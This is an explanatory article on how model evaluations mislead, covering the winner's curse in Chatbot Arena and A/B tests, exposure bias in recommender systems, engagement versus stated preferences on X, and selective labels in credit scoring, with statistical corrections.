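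A developer could test many variants in private and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues simulated how much this would raise the published score. Their summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but the main text reports about 50 points from 20. The gain depends on how much the variants' scores vary, and the two figures imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively.

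Arena replied that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with noise in their scores. Finding the variant that is really better is a proper use of a benchmark, and only the noise produces a winner's curse. Arena ran its own simulation with identical models, starting from real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

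That figure is plausible. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a score by about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 identical models should score about 14 points too high, or somewhat less if many votes are ties. The winner's curse in the strict sense therefore probably added closer to 10 points than 100. A lead of 11 points means winning fewer than 52 percent of votes, but it can still matter when many models have similar scores.

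Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model to Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, so there was no evidence of a difference. That is correct, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have gained four places without improving the model.

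The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. This gap is somewhat larger than chance usually produces, so part of it may reflect a real difference between the versions.

Even a real advantage on Arena may not carry over to other uses. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on data that was 70 percent from Arena. It won 49.9 percent of comparisons with one of Meta's models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, up from 23.5 percent when trained without Arena data. Adding the Arena data slightly lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. Arena points out that an AI judged the answers on Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would respond, but it does show that a model can improve a lot on one test while its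 general knowledge stays about the same.

The paper's other main complaint was how Arena retired models. Arena officially listed only 47 of the 243 models as retired, but 205 had almost stopped appearing in contests without any announcement. This affected 80 percent of proprietary models and nearly 90 percent of openly available ones. A retired model keeps a score based on old votes while visitors' requests change. For example, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1 percent in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the rank of all four. This problem is separate from the winner's curse, but it also makes a high rank harder to interpret.

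Arena denied favouring large companies. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several variants if there was capacity, and that larger companies submitted more because they built more. It has since changed some of its practices. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* provides for a public list of retired models from June 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* calls a privately tested model's score preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after release. Under the policy Arena (2026) updated in April, a developer must confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

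New votes reduce the winner's curse, but they eliminate it only if Arena discards the votes that helped the variant win. If it adds 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, for example, an 11-point bias falls to about 7 points. Arena still lets developers test several variants privately and gives them the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every variant's score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. An outsider who doesn't know how many variants a developer tried can't work out how much to discount the best one's score.

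### A/B tests and the launches that pass them

A company can also suffer from the winner's curse when it tests one change at a time, because it launches only the changes that do well. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Meta, where teams use A/B tests both to decide what to launch and to estimate what the launch achieved.

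Suppose that a recommendation model really raises purchases by 0.5 percent, and that an A/B test measures the effect with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. To pass the usual significance test, the measured gain has to be at least 0.98 percent, nearly twice the true gain. The model has only a 17 percent chance of passing, and if it passes, the measured gain will average about 1.25 percent. Every launch report would overstate the benefit. With 16 times as many users, the standard error would fall to 0.125 points, the model would nearly always pass, and the measured gain would average 0.51 percent when it did.

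Companies with mature products are especially likely to overrate the winner of a test, because most of the changes they try have little effect. Berman and colleagues matched a simulation to experiments on the platform of Optimizely, a company that runs A/B tests for other businesses. They took 82 percent of the versions in those experiments to have no effect. Each simulated experiment had 5,700 visitors, and an ordinary version had a success rate of 63.3 percent. If a customer divided these visitors among ten equally good versions, the one with the highest score would appear about 3 percentage points better than it was. With two versions, the error would be about half a point. Different corrections again did best for different purposes in the simulation, but choosing the version with the highest uncorrected score gave the lowest regret for any number of versions from two to ten.

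A randomised A/B test is still much better evidence for a launch than a comparison of sales before and after a change, because random assignment rules out many other explanations for a difference between the groups. But a company that launches only the changes that did well in its tests, and reports the gains measured in those same tests, will overstate how much the changes helped.

### Correcting the score

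The cheapest correction is shrinkage, which pulls a measured effect towards the typical effect of similar experiments. The noisier the measurement, the stronger the pull. If the typical effect is about zero, the formula is:

corrected effect = measured effect × τ / (τ + σ²)

Here τ is the variance of the true effects in past experiments and σ is the standard error of the current one. If the standard deviation of the true effects and the standard error are both 0.5 percentage points, the formula halves the measured effect. The recommendation model's measured gain of 1.25 percent becomes about 0.6 percent, much closer to the true gain of 0.5 percent.

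Using the same τ for every experiment can shrink a rare big success too much. With these numbers, it would cut a measured gain of 5 percent to 2.5 percent. Mudd and colleagues' hybrid method allows for a wider spread of true effects when the measured effect is large, so it would cut the 5 percent only to about 4.8 percent. But it also corrects smaller gains less, cutting the 1.25 percent gain to 0.8 percent instead of 0.6.

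Mudd and colleagues tested these methods on 167 experiments at Meta, in each of which the company had later tried the same change again on a fresh sample. They measured how far each estimate was from the result of the retest:

| Estimate from the first experiment | Average distance from the retest (× 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.280 |
| Same shrinkage for every experiment | 1.121 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 |

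Shrinkage reduced the average error by 12 percent, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21 percent, so on real experiments the corrected estimates predicted the next result better than the raw ones did. These figures don't measure how much Meta's original results overstated the effects, because they include errors in both directions and the retests were noisy too. The researchers all worked at Meta and were testing a method they had designed, so results from another company would be useful.

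How well shrinkage works depends on whether past experiments are a fair guide to the current one and on what the company does with failed attempts. Mudd and colleagues explain that a well-chosen shrinkage correction needs no further adjustment when a company tests many different changes and estimates the effects of those it launches. But if the company tests one change several times and counts only the successful runs, ordinary shrinkage isn't enough. The same is true if a developer resubmits a model until it passes.

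A fresh-sample retest depends less on assumptions. The company picks the winner, tests it again on new users and reports only the second score. The luck that helped the model win doesn't carry over to the new sample, so in the chatbot example the winner would score 70 percent on average. The company has to commit in advance to reporting the second score, because running retests until one looks good would bring back the winner's curse. Retests also use up time and users, and Mudd and colleagues consider them prohibitively expensive on a large scale. They are more practical for a developer that releases one major model a year than for a company running thousands of experiments.

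Companies can check many launches at once with a long-running holdout group. They choose a small share of users at random and give them none of the new features or models for several months, while everyone else gets each launch. The difference between the groups at the end estimates the combined effect of all the launches, without using the test results that led the company to pick them. Suppose a team launches 20 changes in a year, each with a true effect of 0.5 percent and a measured effect of 1.25 percent. Adding up the launch reports gives a gain of 25 percent, but the holdout comparison should show about 10 percent.

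A holdout group can't identify which launches disappointed. Some of the shortfall may have other causes, such as users losing interest in a novelty or two features interfering with each other. The company also has to keep the old version running, and the users in the group go without any real improvements. It would be wrong to withhold an urgent safety fix from them.

Retests and holdout groups correct for luck, but they can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. If Epic had retested its sepsis model on new patients but still identified sepsis from billing codes, the model would probably have scored well again.

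## Recommender systems judged on data they produced

Testing the winning model again on fresh data removes the luck from its score, but the model already in use may have shaped the fresh data too. This is a common problem with recommender systems, which pick a few videos, products or posts to show each person. Researchers mostly test new recommenders offline, on records of what people clicked, bought or rated. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) calls this the dominant approach despite its limitations. The records usually come from a site that already had a recommender, and people had little chance to click on items it didn't show them. A new recommender's score therefore depends partly on how closely it resembles the one already in use.

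### How the loop works

Suppose a site has 1,000 users and two items, A and B.

1. The incumbent shows A to 900 users and B to the other 100, chosen at random.
2. A gets 90 clicks and B gets 20, so 10 percent of the people who saw A clicked it, and 20 percent of those who saw B.
3. The developers keep the 110 clicks as a test set. To score a candidate, they hide each click and check whether the candidate would have recommended the item that the user clicked.
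4. A candidate that recommends A to everyone gets 90 of the 110 right, or 82 percent. A candidate that recommends B to everyone gets 18 percent.

The developers would release the candidate that recommends A, although people shown B are twice as likely to click it as people shown A are to click A. The new model would show B to nobody, so the next test set would contain no clicks on B.

This distortion is called exposure bias. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) says it occurs whenever a model's earlier recommendations affect what users do and therefore what the site records. This selection effect has two sources. One is overexposure, which benefited Item A because the incumbent showed it more often. The other is competition between items. A good film that always appears beside a huge hit will get fewer clicks than it would beside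 a dull one. Over several generations of models, exposure bias favours popular items and can lead to poor recommendations for people with unusual tastes.

### Viadeo's two unchanging recommenders

The clearest demonstration comes from Viadeo, a professional social network whose members could list skills such as project management on their profiles. Viadeo sent members personal suggestions of skills to add in two campaigns, 330 and 430 days after it introduced this feature. In *Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2015), researchers from the company and a Paris university tested how the campaigns affected offline scores.

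The researchers built two very simple recommenders, each of which suggested its own fixed list of five skills to every member. The first list held the five skills that Viadeo's own system recommended most often between days 320 and 480. The second held the five most common skills on day 300 among those that Viadeo never recommended in that period. To score a list, the researchers repeatedly picked a random member and a random skill from that member's profile, and checked whether the skill was on the list. The data covered 34,448 members and 35,741 skills.

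Although neither list changed, the score of the list that agreed with Viadeo's system rose by more than 25 percent from day 300 to day 500, while the score of the other fell by 33 percent. If the two had started with equal scores, the first would have finished with almost twice the score of the second.

Skills on the second list became less likely to be drawn even though nobody had removed them from any profile. If a member has five skills, one of them on that list, a random draw from the profile picks the listed skill one time in five. If the member accepts two of Viadeo's suggestions, the profile has seven skills and the draw picks the listed skill one time in seven, a fall of 29 percent.

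Part of the rise may have come from the favoured list describing members better than before, since those who accepted a suggestion presumably had the skill. But accepting a suggestion takes one click, and de Myttenaere and colleagues point out that people may do it because they are drawn to something new. The experiment has no independent measure of which list was more useful. The researchers also chose the two lists with hindsight to be as different as possible, so most candidates would probably gain or lose less.

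*Reducing Offline Evaluation Bias in Recommendation Systems* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper on the same experiment, calls the result a "winner take all" situation. The algorithm that wins the first comparison goes into use and its recommendations change the data, so it will probably win the next comparison too, even if it would have lost a fair one.

The researchers tried to correct the test by weighting each skill so that the test drew it about as often as before the campaigns. Weighting just 20 skills kept the favoured list's score fairly steady, but the other list needed more. The method worked less well on two realistic recommenders, which suggest skills held by similar members. Their scores fell sharply after the first campaign, and weighting only reduced the fall, because weights on individual skills cannot reverse the campaigns' effect on which members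 looked alike.

### Four films out of 3,449

Viadeo's experiment followed fixed recommenders over time. Exposure bias can also change which of two models scores higher at a single point in time. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) found this in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, using MovieLens, a widely used set of film ratings. They compared two standard models, BPR and WMF, on a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model puts films the user liked near the top of its list. Then they split the test ratings by how much exposure they estimated each film had received.

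| Test ratings | BPR | WMF |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,449 films | 0.373 | 0.369 |
| The 3,445 less exposed films (99% of ratings) | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| The 4 most exposed films (1% of ratings) | 0.695 | 0.418 |

BPR wins the usual test because it does so well on four films. If each group counts in proportion to its share of the ratings, WMF wins by 0.351 to 0.344.

Jadidinejad and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. The name doesn't quite fit, since each model does better in one of the groups here. They also argue that any reasonable evaluation should rank WMF higher, but the MovieLens data don't support so strong a claim. They estimated exposure from the number of ratings a film had, so they couldn't distinguish films the site had promoted from films people had sought out.

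Two other datasets allowed a better check because they included ratings of items chosen at random rather than by a recommender. In one, 5,400 users of Yahoo's music service each rated 10 random songs. In the other, 290 people in a simulated shop each rated 24 coats they picked themselves and 16 picked at random. Jadidinejad and colleagues ranked 104 models with the usual offline test and again with the random ratings. The two rankings put about 81 percent of pairs of models in the same order for music, but only about 60 percent for coats, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Scoring more and less exposed items separately, then averaging the scores weighted by each group's share of the ratings, raised these figures to about 86 and 64 percent. For the five most exposed coats alone, the figure was about 40 percent, which is worse than chance.

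The coat dataset is small, and factors other than exposure also affect offline rankings. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that changing how researchers split the data into training and test sets can substantially reorder the models. It adds that offline rankings often don't match how the models perform with real users.

### How much the recommender changes what people watch

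The most recent measurement, *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), uses 2022 data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The app occasionally replaced one video in a user's list with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. Zhang and colleagues could therefore compare the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos when the recommender chose who saw what and when the video was drawn at random.

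The average watch ratio (the share of a video's length that the user watched, capped at 1) was 0.336 when the recommender chose the videos and 0.133 when they were chosen at random. About 73 percent of the gap arose because people watched the same video for longer when it was in the recommender's lists than when it appeared at random. The rest arose because the recommender showed some videos more than others.

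The recommender is meant to show videos to people who will like them, so the gap is partly a sign that it works. Part of the gap may also come from where each video appeared in the list, which the data don't record. But the production figures greatly overstate how much people in general like a video, or a type of video. Here, exposure distorted the order of the categories much less than the level of their scores, which is less alarming than the coat result. The categories' ranking in the production data had a correlation of 0.78 with their ranking under random choice, and seven of the ten best categories were the same. The comparison covers only about half of the eligible users, those with enough varied viewing.

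### Weighting clicks by the chance of exposure

If a developer knows how likely the incumbent was to show each item, inverse propensity weighting can correct for exposure. The propensity *p* is the probability that the system would show a given item to a given user, and each click counts as 1/*p* clicks:

estimated clicks if everyone saw the item = sum of 1/*p* over the clicks it received

In the example with 1,000 users, the incumbent showed A with probability 0.9, so A's 90 clicks become 90/0.9 = 100. It showed B with probability 0.1, so B's 20 clicks become 20/0.1 = 200. After weighting, B has twice as many clicks as A, which matches the rates at which people clicked, although A had more in the raw counts. The developer can also predict how a candidate model would do without releasing it. A model that showed B to everyone should get about 200 clicks, and one that showed each item to a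 random half of the users should get about 150, compared with the incumbent's 110.

*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes how Netflix evaluates the models that choose pictures and video previews to advertise its titles. For a small fraction of traffic, a separate system chooses among the candidate pictures at random, with known probabilities, and logs the probability of each choice. Netflix can then use the same data to compare new models with the current one, without an A/B test.

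Weighting can't help with an item that the incumbent never showed, because its propensity is zero and it has no clicks to weight. The same problem can arise for particular users. Suppose the incumbent had shown B to the 100 people it rated most likely to click, instead of 100 random ones. The other 900 would have had no chance of seeing B, and the estimate of 200 clicks would probably be far too high. The large gap that Zhang and colleagues found within the same videos suggests that this error could be serious in practice.

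Weighting also fails when nobody recorded the propensities. Many public datasets contain clicks or ratings but no record of what else people saw, so researchers have to guess. If they guess that B's propensity is 0.2 instead of 0.1, B's estimate falls to 100 and ties with A's. If they guess 0.05, B's estimate rises to 400. Jadidinejad and colleagues had to estimate propensities from popularity and assumed they were the same for every user. With these estimates, weighting did not bring the offline ranking of the 104 models significantly closer to the ranking from random ratings. They attribute this to very uneven weights, which let a few ratings dominate the result.

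Uneven weights make some estimates imprecise even when the propensities are exactly right. B's estimate of 200 clicks has a standard error of about 40, compared with about 10 for A. If the incumbent had shown B to only 10 people and two had clicked, the estimate would still be 200, but with a standard error of about 126. One more click would have raised the estimate to 300.

Showing some items at random solves most of these problems but has drawbacks. In the Kuaishou data, people watched about 60 percent less of a video when it appeared at random. If a site chose 1 percent of its videos that way, total viewing would fall by about 0.6 percent, assuming the same gap applied and no users left. De Myttenaere and colleagues worried that random items could hurt a company's revenue and public image, and Jadidinejad and colleagues doubted that users would tolerate a stream of irrelevant items.

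How much harm randomising does depends on what the site randomises. A poorly chosen picture for a film does Netflix less harm than a poorly chosen film would. A site can also favour the items it expects to do well, provided that every item keeps a known chance of appearing, though estimates for rarely shown items will be noisy. Even a small amount of random data can help correct ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues used nine days of random data to work out a correction for each category of video, then applied the corrections to the following eight days of ordinary data. The average error was 0.025 on the watch ratio scale, compared with 0.053 when they corrected every category by the same amount.

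### What an A/B test fixes

An A/B test avoids the main problem by showing the candidate's choices to randomly selected users, who can click on items that the incumbent would not have shown them. The developers can then observe how people react instead of guessing.

Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the games platform Roblox, explain in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* how the incumbent can still influence the result. In a typical test, a small group gets the candidate while everyone else stays with the incumbent, so the candidate's training data come mostly from the incumbent's users. Content creators have no reason yet to adapt to the candidate, and a multiplayer game that it promotes may not attract enough players at once to be fun. Zheng and Zhao define the resulting bias as the effect measured in the test minus the effect of giving the candidate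 to everybody. If a new ranking method raises playing time by 0.5 percent in a small test but would raise it by 2 percent after a full launch, the bias is −1.5 percentage points.

Zheng and Zhao report two live examples. A new thumbnail design showed no significant effect in tests before each of two launches but a gain afterwards, possibly because creators had updated their images to suit it. Changes to ranking methods also showed small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch. They give no figures for either example, and other things may have changed between the test and the later measurement. It is still plausible that the tests understated the gains. This is the opposite of the error in A/B test winners' scores, which are inflated, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

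Training each model only on data from its own test group would be fairer but would take a lot of resources. A less demanding check is to raise the candidate model's share of users in stages, up to half, and see whether its measured effect grows.

### Engagement and what people say they want

Even a perfect A/B test needs a measure of success. For recommenders this is usually engagement, meaning actions such as clicking, replying, sharing and watching, which developers also train the models to increase. If a model raises engagement in an A/B test, that validates the claim that it increases engagement, as it was trained to do. Platforms often also claim that the model shows people what they want to see, and that claim needs other evidence.

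Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected such evidence about Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and recorded, for each user, the first 10 tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them and the 10 most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Each user then saw all of these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

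In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. Survey respondents rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24).

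Milli and colleagues had trusted the A/B tests to some extent. Before collecting any data, they predicted that the algorithm's tweets would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms use A/B tests to find the algorithms that keep people coming back, which pleasant feelings should encourage. This prediction was the only one of their five main hypotheses that failed. Readers did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

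People liked the algorithm's overall selection slightly more, so these results don't show that it failed by their own standards. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and judging about 20 tweets one by one is unlike scrolling a feed. Asking people what they want has drawbacks too. When the researchers re-ranked each person's tweets by their answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

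A newer study of X found a similar mismatch and a possible reason for it. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans.

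People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but replied to content that fitted them less well, perhaps to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If X still works roughly that way, arguing with a post may lead it to show the user more posts like that one. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual behaviour include only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. But it suggests that the problem is more with which kinds of engagement a platform counts, and how heavily, than with measuring engagement itself.

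### The case for engagement

Defenders of engagement can point to how long people keep using a platform. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that in experiments, users whose feeds are ranked by predicted engagement consistently stay with a platform substantially longer than users with chronological feeds. If the ranking merely tricked people into clicking, many would probably get tired of it and leave. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, similarly notes that engagement goes with retention, and that higher retention should mean customers are better off. The argument is stronger for a service like Netflix, whose customers decide whether to keep paying, than for a free network that people may find hard to leave because their friends use it.

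Retention is a better measure than clicks because it is harder to raise with a misleading headline. But it takes longer to measure, and developers can seldom trace a user's return to one recommendation, so they look for quick signals that predict it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examined people who had been visiting a platform on at most one day a week. About 4 percent became regular visitors, active on at least three days in each of two later weeks. Several shallow kinds of engagement changed from a good sign to a bad one, or the reverse, once the analysis accounted for how many items each person had seen. Saving items and exploring varied content in depth remained good signs. A platform that judges its models by shallow signals may thus reward them for showing people more items, whether or not those items give anyone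 a reason to return.

Retention and survey results needn't conflict. Milli and colleagues report that some companies already use survey answers in ranking and have found that this helps keep users. A developer who wants to claim that people value a feed could use all three measures in the same A/B test, and would learn most where their results differ.

### Facebook's ranking fault

Facebook downranks some posts, moving them down the News Feed to limit their reach when its engagement-based ranking would otherwise spread them. According to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), a software bug entered this system in 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, when engineers saw a sudden surge of misinformation in the feed. Posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged were getting up to 30 percent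 more views worldwide instead of being suppressed.

The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge died down after a few weeks and then returned several times until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. Press coverage, including *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022), gave the duration as six months, though the dates come to about five. During that time the system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The internal report estimated that the bug had exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks", which doesn't mean that half of the views were of harmful posts. The bug didn't affect Facebook's ability to delete posts that broke its rules outright.

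A spokesperson for Meta, Facebook's owner, confirmed the fault. The company had detected it on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics, but the spokesperson said that it "has not had any meaningful, long-term impact on our metrics". If that is right, someone watching only the long-term figures would have seen nothing wrong. The engineers noticed the fault because misinformation had increased. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had written in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. An A/B test judged by clicks and time spent could therefore easily have counted the extra views as a success.

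## Credit models judged only on the people they accepted

When a lender turns down an applicant, it usually never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so a credit scoring model's record covers only the people it accepted. A video app can occasionally show people videos its recommender would have passed over and record whether they watch them, but lenders seldom approve applicants the model would reject to see whether they repay.

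### What a low default rate leaves out

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and a lender's model accepts 400 of them. Of these, 20 default, a rate of 5 percent. If 300 of the 600 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the model has prevented many defaults. If only 30 would have, the default rate is 5 percent in both groups, and the lender could have done just as well by choosing 400 applicants at random. The lender's records show the same 20 defaults in either case. The low default rate is good evidence that most people this lender accepts repay, but by itself it is no evidence that the people it rejects would have defaulted.

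A label is the outcome that a machine learning model learns to predict, and here past decisions determine which labels exist. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017, with bail as their main example, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). A court can see whether the defendants it releases commit new crimes before trial, but not whether those it detains would have done so. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists loans, school admissions, hiring and healthcare as other areas where the problem arises. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) attributes the difficulty to test data that come from the same decision system people want to improve.

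How much a lender can recover from its records depends on why the outcomes are missing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard statistical definitions of missing data to credit. Let X be everything the lender recorded about an applicant, y whether the applicant would default, and a whether the lender accepted them.

- Outcomes are missing at random if P(a | X, y) = P(a | X). Among applicants with the same recorded details, future defaulters were as likely to get a loan as everyone else. This holds if the lender always follows a model that uses only X.
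- Outcomes are missing not at random if P(a | X, y) ≠ P(a | X). Acceptance then also depended on something outside the recorded details that is related to repayment. For example, staff may overrule the model and reject people who have a court judgment against them, without that judgment being part of X.

A lender can rarely tell which of these applies, because it didn't record the factors that would settle the question.

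"Missing at random" is a confusing name because it includes a lender that rejects everyone below a fixed score. Such a lender has no accepted low-scoring applicants from whom to learn about the rejected ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore also assumes strict overlap to get exact answers, meaning that applicants of every kind must have had some chance of acceptance. A firm cut-off violates this assumption, just as reweighting clicks cannot correct for an item that a recommender never shows. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, likewise argue that standard corrections often fail here even when nothing relevant is hidden.

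### A simulated lender that learns from its own approvals

Kozodoi and colleagues built a simulation to find out how far a lender could go wrong. They called it the acceptance loop.

1. The computer generates a batch of applicants. In the population the researchers assumed, only 30 percent were good risks.
2. A scoring model accepts the applicants with the lowest predicted risk.
3. The outcomes of the accepted applicants join the training data. Those of the rejected applicants stay hidden.
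4. The computer retrains the model on the larger dataset and applies it to the next batch. The loop runs 500 times.

The researchers then estimated the bad rate, the share of defaulters among the people the model would accept. When they tested the model on past borrowers, as a lender would, the rate was 1.4 percent. On a fresh sample of all applicants, whose outcomes they knew because they had simulated them, the rate was 20.95 percent, about 15 times what the lender would have expected.

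The gap arises partly because a test on past borrowers selects from people the lender had already screened. If a lender accepts the safest 30 percent of applicants, and the test then takes the safest 30 percent of those, it measures the safest 9 percent of all applicants. New applicants haven't been through the earlier screening. The model's training data also included few bad risks, which made its predictions too optimistic.

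A model that cuts the share of defaulters from 70 percent to 21 percent is still useful, but a lender that had set its interest rates expecting 1.4 percent to default could be in serious trouble. The missing outcomes also made the model worse. A model trained on everyone, including rejected applicants, had a bad rate about 6 percentage points lower on average, so the damage to the model was much smaller than the error in the estimate of its performance. Both effects depend heavily on the acceptance rate, because the smaller the share of applicants a lender accepts, the less its borrowers resemble its applicants.

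### 1,967 loans approved at random

Real lenders rarely have data that could confirm such a result, but Kozodoi and colleagues obtained some from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many that it would normally have rejected. Of these loans, 66 percent went bad, meaning that the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Among the 39,579 applicants Monedo accepted in the usual way, 39 percent had loans that went bad.

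These two figures together make it possible to estimate how many of the rejections were right, which the ordinary loans alone would not. Monedo historically accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants. If the random sample and the ordinary borrowers came from the same pool, between 73 and 84 percent of the rejected applicants would have gone bad. So most of the rejections were right, but between one in six and one in four of the people Monedo turned away would have repaid.

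The researchers used the random loans to check several ways of predicting a model's performance. They measured AUC, among other things, which here is the chance that a model rates a bad borrower as riskier than a good one. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error of each method.

| Method of estimating performance | Error in AUC | Error in bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | .1234 | .0356 |
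| Reweight accepted applicants | .1277 | .0315 |
| Bayesian method | .0111 | .0130 |

The true AUC was about 0.80, so an error of 0.1234 could make the model look mediocre (0.68) or excellent (0.92). The table gives the size of the error but not its direction. The bad rate was off by about 3.6 percentage points, compared with 20 in the simulation. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how the problem arises than of how large it would be at a particular lender.

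Kozodoi and colleagues' Bayesian method includes rejected applicants in the test. An existing model estimates each rejected applicant's probability of default, and the method randomly draws an outcome using that probability. It then calculates the AUC, or any other measure, for accepted and rejected applicants together. It repeats the draw and the calculation until the average result stabilizes.

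This brings back some circularity, because the probabilities can come from the same model that rejected these people. If that model gives a 70 percent chance of default to a group who would nearly all repay, the method will count most of them as defaulters and the test will not expose the mistake. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the probabilities, the estimates got worse but were still better than those that ignored rejected applicants. The method therefore looks useful for forecasting losses, but it is a poor way to find out whether a lender has been wrongly rejecting a particular group.

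Testing on accepted applicants can also lead a lender to choose the wrong model. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, ranked a set of models by their AUC on accepted applicants, then on a sample that included both accepted and rejected applicants. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.0132, so a lender using the first ranking would have done about as well choosing at random. The models were all of one type with different settings, and the real differences between them may have been small. Testing on accepted applicants might work better for telling a good model from a poor one.

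### Guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved

Lenders have tried for decades to fill in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, a practice known as reject inference. The crudest method labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Other methods use the applicant's credit bureau score or record on an earlier loan, or predict the outcome with a model trained on accepted applicants. In parceling, the lender groups rejected applicants by predicted risk and randomly labels a share of each group as defaulters. The lender can set that share higher than the default rate among accepted applicants with the same score, but has to decide how much higher.

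Reweighting leaves the rejected applicants unlabelled and gives more weight to accepted ones who resemble them:

weight = share of all applicants who are like this one / share of accepted applicants who are like this one

If self-employed people make up 20 percent of applicants but 5 percent of borrowers, each self-employed borrower counts four times. This assumes that the self-employed people who got loans are similar to those who didn't, apart from differences the lender recorded.

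The Heckman model allows for hidden differences between accepted and rejected applicants. It fits one equation for acceptance and another for default, and estimates whether their unexplained parts are related. Suppose staff approve some people with weak-looking files, and these people repay better than their files would suggest. The staff probably noticed something reassuring that the files left out. Rejected applicants with similar files presumably lacked that quality, so the model estimates that they are worse risks than their files suggest. This estimate depends on assumptions about the hidden factors, typically that they follow a normal distribution.

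Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with these methods and with their own, bias-aware self-learning, and tested the models on Monedo's random loans. Their method discards the rejected applicants who are most and least like the accepted ones, labels only those of the rest for whom a simple model gives a confident prediction, and stops when the results no longer improve.

| Training method | Main assumption | AUC | Bad rate |
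|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | Borrowers represent all applicants well enough | .798 | 23.9% |
| Label all rejected applicants as bad | None would have repaid | .668 | 31.4% |
| Parceling | The lender knows how much riskier rejected applicants are | .804 | 24.0% |
| Heckman model | Hidden factors follow a known pattern | .803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | Outcomes are missing at random | .804 | 23.5% |
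| Bias-aware self-learning | A model can safely label some rejected applicants | .817 | 22.1% |

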